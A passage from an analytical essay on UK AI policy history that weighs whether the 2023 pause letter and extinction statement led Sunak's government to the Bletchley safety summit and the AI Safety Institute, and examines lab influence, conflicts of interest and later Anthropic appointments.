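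The resemblance between Sentinel and AISI is the best evidence that the report mattered. The negotiations over access also resembled what the report proposed. Blair and Hague had suggested that companies might pledge to hand over "the codes and other details of their models", and the government asked the labs for their weights that summer.

These similarities do not prove that the report influenced the government, however. Ministers had said in March that the Taskforce would report to the Prime Minister, three months before Blair and Hague recommended that it should. In April, the five AI Council members had proposed their "proving ground" for testing models. By 12 June, the day before the report was published, Sunak had announced the summit, the promise of access and the plan for safety research. Phillips and his colleagues may have discussed their ideas with No 10 earlier, but there is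 no record of it. The report therefore cannot explain the government's turn to frontier AI safety, though it may well have influenced what Hogarth's unit became.

The government also left out the most demanding parts. It adopted something like the laboratory, but gave it no path to legal powers and no role in slowing development.

### The case that the companies steered ministers

Critics of the summit argued that the labs had encouraged ministers to worry about distant catastrophes because such worries lead to research and voluntary promises, while present harms such as bias, monopoly and misuse of data lead to fines.

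The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, made this case in October 2023 after examining the backgrounds of people on the Taskforce. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) is a version of the same investigation. The Citizens saw two influences at work. One was large technology companies, which stood to gain if rules kept out smaller rivals. The other was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and whose donors have paid for much of the research on extinction risk. The main connections they found were these:

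- Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind, invested in Clifford's company in 2017 and again in 2022, when it raised £130 million.
- Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, when it gave OpenAI $30 million.
- Bengio's institute, Mila, had received $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016.
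- David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.

DSIT did not reply when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, or how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice. It should have replied, because Hogarth had agreed to sell shares and the public had a fair interest in knowing what rules applied to his colleagues.

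The connections show where the Taskforce found its people more clearly than what those people wanted. Bengio does not fit the critics' account well, because he signed the pause letter, which asked Google's laboratory to stop training its largest models. Many researchers funded by effective altruist donors wanted to slow the labs down, so the two influences that The Citizens combined often conflicted.

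A more persuasive version of the argument is that donors shape the supply of experts. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and OpenAI has offered grants for work on superhuman AI since 2023. Money on that scale pays for careers, organisations and tests. When a government suddenly wants advice on frontier AI, it finds the people those donors have supported, even if nobody has lobbied it. The Taskforce's list of partners fits this account quite well.

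The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that talk of extinction drew the attention of politicians and the public away from enforcing the laws that already applied to AI companies. The institute also doubts the companies' sincerity, pointing out that Sam Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" but was opposing a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

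The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses for its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), and concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated. It also thought there was a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to control the rules, and wanted better safeguards against it in DSIT and AISI.

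But the peers did not conclude that the companies had already captured the policy. They also wanted compulsory safety tests for the most dangerous models and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. Compulsory tests would not have suited a company that had promoted talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation.

### What the labs did not get, and did not need

The labs did not need to frighten anyone to keep British regulation light, because ministers had preferred existing regulators and voluntary measures since 2018. In March 2023, two months before the three chief executives came to Downing Street, ministers had called rules for foundation models premature. Talk of extinction put this arrangement at risk. After Bletchley, Labour's Peter Kyle, then in opposition, used it to argue for binding requirements. Ritchie and colleagues quote him as saying it was "not good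 enough" for an "inaction man" to describe such dangers and then decline to act.

TIME's account of the 24 May meeting is also some evidence that Sunak was pressing the labs, rather than the executives choosing the subject. According to TIME, the executives were politely discussing opportunities for the British economy when Sunak surprised them by saying he wanted to talk about risks. The evidence is limited because the account relies on two unnamed people, who may have wanted to flatter him, and because DeepMind had already discussed frontier risks with him in April.

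The government asked the labs for more access than they wanted to give, including to their models' weights. This is stronger evidence that it was not simply following the companies' wishes.

Critics can fairly answer that the labs won. TIME reports that AISI often withheld its findings and whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The government also hoped these companies would expand in Britain, which gave it a reason not to annoy them. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, defended the arrangement by saying that decisions about such technology need a body that is "genuinely representing people", and that only governments can provide one. But people cannot easily judge how well AISI represents them when they cannot see most of its results.

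The companies therefore seem to have influenced the terms of the policy more than its direction. They could decide what to show testers and what to promise. There is less evidence that they persuaded Sunak to care about safety, apart from their signatures on the extinction statement and whatever they said to him in private.

### Jobs at Anthropic

Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, which revived the suspicion that he had favoured AI labs with his future career in mind. At the time, former ministers had to consult a watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), before taking such jobs. ACOBA set out its findings in a September 2025 letter to Sunak, *Business Appointment Application* (ACOBA, 2025).

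The committee found that Sunak had met Anthropic once as Prime Minister, at a roundtable, and never one-to-one. He might also have come across its staff at large events such as the summit. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he had done in office.

The committee was more cautious about the policy as a whole. It called Sunak "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit" and accepted that his initiatives could appear to benefit a company such as Anthropic, directly or indirectly. For two years after he left office, he was barred from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, initiating contact with it on the company's behalf, and advising on bids for government work. He could still advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak told the committee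 that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

These findings are useful but narrow. The roundtable was the 24 May meeting, which three companies attended and which led to the promise of model access, so "once" is accurate but understates the contact's importance. The committee relied mainly on information from Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office. It asked whether a job might be a reward or give a company an unfair advantage, and did not investigate whether the labs had shaped British policy.

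Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff in No 10, also joined Anthropic, in its external affairs team. ACOBA considered his case in an earlier letter, in May 2025. He had attended the same Downing Street meeting as an observer and said he had not spoken. He got the job by answering an advertisement, and the committee judged that there was limited risk the job was a reward. Clifford later went to work for Anthropic too. According to ACOBA's register, Sunak also took an advisory post in October 2025 at Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI.

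Three men closely involved in the 2023 policy later went to work for Anthropic, one of the labs it concerned. That is uncomfortable, but it is poor evidence of their motives at the time. By Sunak's account, Anthropic did not approach him until he had stopped leading his party, and in 2023 it was the smallest of the three companies involved. AI companies also naturally recruit people who have worked on AI policy, whatever they did in government.

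### Growth, Brexit and a legacy

Sunak had plenty of reasons to want a leading role in AI, apart from any belief that it might kill people. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, was warning of "significant structural challenges" in the economy. Sunak had an MBA from Stanford and had invested in technology companies before entering politics, so he was inclined to look to technology for growth. In the white paper, Donelan wrote that Brexit had left Britain "free to establish a regulatory approach" that would make it an AI superpower.

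Britain also had few other ways to influence the technology. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, it lacked America's control over the industry, the EU's large market and China's economic weight. But it had DeepMind, good universities, respected officials and decent relations with most of the governments concerned, which suited it to hosting a summit. Hosting one also cost far less than competing at the frontier.

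Blair and Hague made the economic and diplomatic case more openly than ministers did. They called safe AI a "tailor-made golden opportunity" for British leadership and thought it would attract talent and investment. Britain had 1.3 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. They thought the country depended too heavily on one American-owned laboratory and might become irrelevant without something like Sentinel.

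Sunak was also behind in the polls and had to call an election within about a year. On the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech, Gill (2023) wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a piece for the Institute for Government think tank, that the prime minister might have decided AI was his best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. That would explain why he arranged an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules.

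Gill thought that Sunak "should also be taken at his word", since the summit was unlikely to win many votes. This is a good point, because Sunak could have chosen a more popular subject, and he would have avoided frightening the public about AI if he had wanted only investment.

After the summit, Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, was a little more suspicious, describing Sunak as having "one eye on his legacy – and perhaps another on his future". Some commentators expected him to move to Silicon Valley, and his deferential interview with Elon Musk at the end of the summit had encouraged them. Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026 that, contrary to expectations, he had not left for California, though by then he had taken the two advisory jobs.

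Gill had said the gamble should be judged by whether Britain, three years later, was at the forefront of an international AI network and secretariat modelled on the climate panel. The result in late 2026 is mixed. Britain still runs the secretariat for Bengio's scientific report, but the United States no longer backs it.

All these motives predated the turn to AI safety. Productivity had been weak for years, Britain had left the EU in 2020, and Boris Johnson's ministers had wanted to set the world's digital rules. In March 2023 the same ambitions led to a white paper about growth and a Taskforce with the same aim. They explain why Sunak was so quick to take the lead once AI safety emerged as a cause, and why he refused to legislate. But they don't explain why he chose safety over an uncontroversial summit topic such as medical research or technical standards.

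### National security

Security officials had their own reasons to pay attention. In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Ritchie and colleagues describe Sunak as watching the contest between the two countries grow. By the summer of 2023, researchers were also arguing that the next models might help people carry out biological or cyber attacks.

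The government took national security seriously enough to put the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser on the Taskforce's advisory board. Computer Weekly noticed that the government's announcement had added "IYKYK", short for "if you know you know", to the deputy national security adviser's entry.

The work that followed was consistent with the board. For example, testers examined Google's Gemini Ultra for such dangers before its release and found no significant new risks, two people told TIME. The institute's later change of name from "Safety" to "Security" suited much of the work it had done from the beginning.

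Security also had a political advantage, because a Conservative government that disliked regulating business could still accept that defending the country was its job. Even the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which thought the government too preoccupied with catastrophe, wanted faster action on cyberattacks and terrorism. The committee also saw an "intelligence blind spot", because nobody had agreed which warning signs would show that a catastrophic risk was approaching.

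It is less clear that the security services started any of this. In March 2023 the government announced the Taskforce in its national security strategy, which presented foundation models as a source of British strength rather than a threat. The security officials joined the board only after Hogarth arrived. He said he was responding to warnings from people at the frontier of AI, so concern seems to have spread from researchers to the state as much as the other way round. But intelligence agencies do not publish their advice to Prime Ministers, and GCHQ may have pressed Sunak privately.

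Security also does not explain the most unusual part of the summit, its attention to loss of control. Officials had not counted loss of control among the most significant risks in their own security assessment, but Sunak spoke about it at the Royal Society and his government gave it its own round table at Bletchley. To support the concern, he cited scientists and company heads rather than intelligence.

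## How strong is the evidence that the two warnings moved the government?

Sunak clearly found the extinction statement useful, but a Prime Minister can quote a warning to defend a decision he has already made. There are five common ways to check whether a warning caused a policy, and each can produce evidence for or against a causal link.

| Test | What to look for | What would count against influence |
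|---|---|---|
| Timing | The policy changed after the warning | The change, or the decision to make it, came first |
| Wording | Ministers took up the warning's distinctive phrases or demands | Ministers already used the same language, or left the distinctive parts out |
| Testimony | The people who decided say that the warning moved them | They credit something else |
| People | Signatories got jobs in which they could shape the policy | They got no such jobs, or would have got them anyway |
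| Comparison | Governments that heard the warning acted, and others did not | Governments heard similar warnings and did nothing |

A warning may also matter without starting anything. It may only hurry a decision that was coming anyway, or make one easier to defend.

### Timing

Neither warning can explain why the Taskforce exists, because ministers announced it before the date on the pause letter and at first meant its £100 million for growth. Its purpose changed later. Sunak also discussed extreme risks with the labs, obtained a promise of model access, announced the summit and put Hogarth in charge of the Taskforce.

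The pause letter came before all of these changes, so it passes this test. But so do GPT-4, which OpenAI released eight days before the letter's date, and ChatGPT, which it released months earlier. The government's first response is also slight evidence against the letter's influence. On 17 April ministers were still defending the white paper and questioning the signatures. A week later Sunak was discussing the risks of frontier AI with DeepMind. If the letter influenced him, it did so out of public view, in the same weeks when advisers or the labs could also have influenced him.

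Sunak now dates the decision behind the summit to before the extinction statement. In a 2026 podcast, he said he told his staff to do something the day after the three lab leaders came to Downing Street on 24 May. By that account, the decision dates from 25 May, five days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement. Without his account, the evidence for the statement's influence would seem stronger than for the other warning's, since he announced the summit eight days after the statement was published.

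If he remembers correctly, the statement could have caused the decision to hold a summit only if he knew of it privately before it was published, as TIME's account of the meeting implies. It came early enough to have influenced what followed, including Hogarth's appointment on 18 June and the Taskforce's new mission.

### Wording

Ministers never adopted the pause letter's central phrase. Of its seven requests for better governance, Britain met one in 2023 by putting public money into technical safety research. It partly met another, for auditing, through voluntary tests. It created no AI regulator, no liability rules and no system for tracking large amounts of computing power.

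Some of the letter's less famous language is closer to what ministers said later. The Future of Life Institute asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and the government made loss of control one of the summit's two main subjects. The institute also complained that not even the creators of these systems could understand them. Ritchie and colleagues note that Sunak made much the same point in October about the companies testing their own models. He did not credit the letter, and he could have got either idea from almost any alignment researcher.

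The same problem affects outside testing, the closest match between the letter and British policy. The institute wanted "independent outside experts" to audit the labs' safety work. It supported this by quoting OpenAI, which had already written that independent review might at some point be important before companies trained future systems. A minister who favoured outside testing in June 2023 could have got the idea from the letter, from OpenAI or from the AI Council members' plan for a "proving ground".

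The government clearly borrowed from the extinction statement. It paraphrased the statement when it announced the summit, and Sunak read the statement out in full in his October speech. But he had discussed "existential threats" with the labs before the statement was public, so the vocabulary was not new to him.

Sunak used the statement's strongest word, "extinction", to persuade the British public, but he does not seem to have pressed it on other governments. A week before that speech, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he wanted the countries at the summit to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The Declaration's one use of "catastrophic" was therefore probably a British success rather than a compromise forced on him by more cautious guests. He may have judged that nobody would sign a text about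 extinction, or he may have thought extinction unlikely enough to leave out.

The extinction statement could have given him a reason to act, but it contains no policy he could have copied, such as access to models, a testing institute or a summit. The wording on those is a little closer to the pause letter.

### What Sunak and his officials have said

Sunak gave his fullest account of the summit's origin in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a Tools and Weapons interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about two and a half years after Bletchley. Asked what had inspired the summit, he described the visit by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as "a particular moment that led to the summit". He said they had come to tell him that their technology was improving so quickly that it surprised even them, and that it would bring new risks he would have to deal with while in office.

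He recalled thinking about this overnight and telling his team the next day, "We need to do something about this." He wanted a separate meeting of world leaders, with the companies present, because the companies were developing the technology and governments were not. Some people in government were nervous about organising such an event in six months. He does not mention either warning in this part of the interview.

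This is the best testimony there is, because it comes from the man who made the decision and describes a specific cause. It also fits the dates fairly well, since the summit came a little over five months after the meeting. But he was recalling events from three years earlier, and he placed them in "early '23" when they happened in late May. He was also speaking at a Microsoft event as a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. A story about responsible executives and a Prime Minister who listened to them would have suited everyone in the room. The story also helps critics who say the labs set his agenda, though, so it was not entirely convenient for him.

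Sunak now says that the heads of the labs came to warn him, which also conflicts with TIME's account, in which he raised the risks himself and asked about the extinction statement. The truth may be somewhere in between, but the statement played a part in the meeting only if TIME's sources are right. In both versions, Sunak was responding to the heads of the labs in private, not to a public campaign.

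Sunak gave the statement more credit in June 2023, when he said beside Biden that it had reminded governments to work urgently. His memory was fresh then, but he also had a political reason to mention hundreds of experts instead of three businessmen. The two remarks are compatible if he decided on a summit after the meeting and the statement then made him more certain or made the summit easier to announce.

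Sunak's other recent remarks provide less evidence. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026), a summary of his speech at the New Delhi summit, says he explained that the first summit began with safety to address emerging risks. In *Rishi Sunak On AI*, an interview with Elliott (2026), he said that a Prime Minister can drive only "a handful of personal priorities" through the system, and that AI should be one of them. He also said he wished he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming". A politician responding to a public outcry would be less likely to have that regret, so the remark is slight evidence against the idea that the pause letter influenced him through public opinion.

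The people around him gave other explanations. Clifford told MPs about the money going into the next generation of models. Hogarth told the Lords about warnings from people at the frontier of AI, which could include both texts but also many other warnings. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, Hogarth wrote that Nitarshan Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. Donelan had recruited Rajkumar before the extinction statement appeared.

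On the eve of the summit, Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave a more bureaucratic reason for its focus on existential risk. According to ITPro Today, he said Sunak had chosen the subject to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7, which had just published a code of conduct for AI companies. This is plausible, because a host needs a subject that nobody else has taken. It would explain the summit's narrow scope even if Sunak had not suddenly changed his mind about the risk, although he could hardly have chosen that subject if serious people had not been discussing it.

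None of these four credits the pause letter with changing the government's mind, not even Hogarth, who had signed it. The clearest testimony that it did comes from Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. He told ITPro Today that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the March letter, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was well informed, but he was an outsider describing the order of events rather than their cause, and he was also arguing that Britain should legislate as the EU was doing. His remark about "everyone" was unfair to the AI Council, which had written to ministers about large language models in December.

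### What the organisers claimed

The organisers of both warnings claimed rather little influence in Britain, although campaigners have good reason to exaggerate theirs. Six months after the pause letter was published, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main aim had been to "legitimize" a worry that people were afraid to voice in case others called them Luddites, and he was "overwhelmed" by how well this had worked.

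His evidence was mostly American. He pointed to Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. He mentioned the British summit as the next opportunity for politicians to act, but did not call it a result of the letter.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, put more hope in Britain. In September 2023 he told Axios, in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, that he was "pretty hopeful" about the British process, which he considered the best bet for slowing AI down. He dismissed the voluntary promises that companies had made to the White House as "not nearly up to the task". The British process also ended up relying on voluntary promises, so he was probably expecting more than Sunak had offered. His hopes show that the institute approved of the summit, but not that it helped bring the summit about.

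In *The Pause Letter*, written a year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) listed the Bletchley Declaration, Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act in a "flurry of regulatory activity", but he did not say that the letter had caused any of them. He could not have credited the letter with much of the AI Act, which European lawmakers had been working on for about five years. He also wrote that the labs had sped up instead of pausing.

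Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, thought the letter had done harm. He told Axios that its organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed. Hoffman had an interest in the matter because his company was training large models. But Scully's answer in April shows that ministers also found something to criticise in the letter.

The Center for AI Safety has been even more modest. Its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the purpose of the 2023 statement as establishing "a consensus about risks from AI". By that standard, the statement succeeded when the three lab leaders signed it, regardless of what any government did next.

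Tegmark's claim that the letter made it respectable to talk about dangerous AI is plausible for Britain too. The letter could have made ministers more willing to do so without their noticing why. MPs and peers did raise it within weeks. Influence of this kind leaves little evidence, so the silence of Sunak and his advisers counts only weakly against it.

### Signatories in the Taskforce

Several people who led, advised or helped to plan the Taskforce's work signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories includes Hogarth, who signed both warnings, and at least two of the seven original members of his advisory board, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. David Krueger, who helped to plan the research, also signed, as did Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, who later became AISI's chief technology officer and chief scientist.

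Several partners were also connected to the statement. The Center for AI Safety organised it, and the signatories include an engineer at Apollo Research and Marc Warner, the head of Faculty. James Phillips, who helped write the Blair and Hague report, appears on the list as a former adviser to the Prime Minister.

The centre does not say when each person signed, and it kept accepting signatures after publication. But it lists Hogarth as co-author of the *State of AI* report, Leung as a member of OpenAI's staff and Irving as a team leader at Google DeepMind, so they probably signed before they joined the government and were not adopting the government's views.

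It is much harder to show that signing got anyone a job. The statement attracted people who already worried about advanced AI, the Taskforce needed people who understood it, and in 2023 these were often the same people. The signatories include the heads of all three labs, dozens of their staff, and many prominent academics. A government that hired frontier AI researchers without looking at the statement would still have hired many of its signatories.

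Hogarth had also set out his views at length in the Financial Times, which was a much better guide to how he would do the job than his signature. The evidence of influence would be stronger if an official had recruited from the list of signatories, or had approached someone because they had signed, but nobody involved has described this happening.

For the pause letter, the main cases are Hogarth and Bengio. Sunak evidently did not think that signing it disqualified them. The letter's organisers could be pleased with that, but it falls far short of doing what the letter asked.

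Warner's signature is perhaps the most informative. As a member of the AI Council, he had supported the April growth plan, and he could sign a warning about extinction a few weeks later without dropping that support. At least some people whom ministers already consulted shared the concern, so they could have raised it with ministers even if neither document had existed.

### Other governments and earlier warnings

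Washington and Brussels heard the same two warnings as London but acted differently. Biden's executive order covered bias and job losses as well as dangerous models, and the European Parliament extended a law it was already writing. Each government did roughly what its powers and earlier plans made easiest, and Britain, which had a light-touch policy and wanted a role in the world, held a summit. The warnings cannot explain these differences. They might still have pushed all three governments to act sooner, but no similar government missed the warnings, so there is none to compare these three with.

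Britain's own past is a more useful comparison. Ritchie and colleagues recall that in 2014 Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In the same year, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger. In 2015 the government helped a group of universities found the Alan Turing Institute, and over the following years MPs and peers concentrated on bias and data protection. Warnings of extinction from eminent people had therefore been public for nine years without changing how Britain regulated AI.

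Something besides the content of the warnings must have made the difference in 2023. One obvious candidate is ChatGPT, which let ministers and voters try the technology for themselves. Another is that the people building the most powerful systems now shared the concern openly. This suggests that the extinction statement mattered more than the pause letter, because the heads of the three labs signed only the statement. But they also spoke to Sunak in person, and he says the conversation was what struck him.

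### Research on how the issue reached the agenda

The main scholarly account of the British case is the history by Ritchie and colleagues. They arrange policy papers, parliamentary debates, speeches and press reports in order and explain how one led to another. They treat the pause letter as a sign of growing concern outside government and do not try to measure its effect. They are also close to their subject, because one of the three, Markus Anderljung, helped to develop the idea of frontier AI regulation as lead author of a 2023 paper that they cite for its definition.

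Political scientists who study "agenda-setting" ask the narrower question of who gets politicians and the public to think about an issue. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examines this in Sweden after the release of ChatGPT. It cites earlier research suggesting that national media are often the most important influence on the public agenda in countries such as Britain. But it also cites Langer and Gruber's finding that leading politicians and leading media influence each other. A rise in newspaper articles about extinction before Sunak acted would therefore not prove that the press had influenced him, since journalists may have been following what people in Downing Street were telling them.

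No one seems to have published a similar study of Britain. A researcher could do one fairly easily by counting, week by week from late 2022, how often newspapers, MPs and ministers used words such as "existential" and "extinction" about AI, and checking who used them first. If ministers' use rose in April, soon after the pause letter, the case that the letter influenced them would be stronger than it is now. If it rose only in June, the extinction statement and the Downing Street meeting would be more likely causes, though it would still be hard to separate their effects.

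### Would there have been a safety summit without the warnings?

The government would probably have held some kind of summit even without the warnings, because Conservative MPs wanted one and Sunak was looking for a way to lead internationally. But it might not have been about the safety of frontier models.

It is easier to imagine the government's turn to frontier AI safety without the extinction statement than without the other warning. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei would still have come to Downing Street, and if Sunak's memory is right, he would have left the meeting with the same idea. His wish to avoid repeating the G7's work would also have pointed him towards extreme risks. But he would have had more trouble defending the choice. Critics already suspected that the companies were steering him, and a list with hundreds of academics on it gave him a much better answer to them than quoting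 the three executives would have.

Without the statement, the summit's scope might also have been different. Ministers narrowed it to frontier AI over the summer, when the statement was well known and several of its signatories were joining the Taskforce. They might otherwise have given in earlier to the people who wanted bias and jobs on the programme.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the pause letter, because it came two months before the meeting and could have had its effect through many people. Perhaps the letter made it acceptable for the executives to speak more frankly to the Prime Minister. It may also have helped to produce the extinction statement, by showing how many experts were worried and how easily they disagreed over a specific demand. But GPT-4 would have alarmed many of the same scientists anyway. Hinton was free to speak once he left Google, and Hogarth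 had his essay. Without the two documents, the signatories would still have held the same opinions, and several of them could already get a meeting with a minister.

It therefore seems somewhat more likely than not that the government would have held a safety summit without either warning, though with a weaker public case and perhaps a broader programme. This judgement depends heavily on Sunak's recollection of a single evening. If TIME's sources are right that he was already asking about the extinction statement on 24 May, then the statement was part of the conversation that he now says led to the summit, and it is less certain that the summit would have happened without it.
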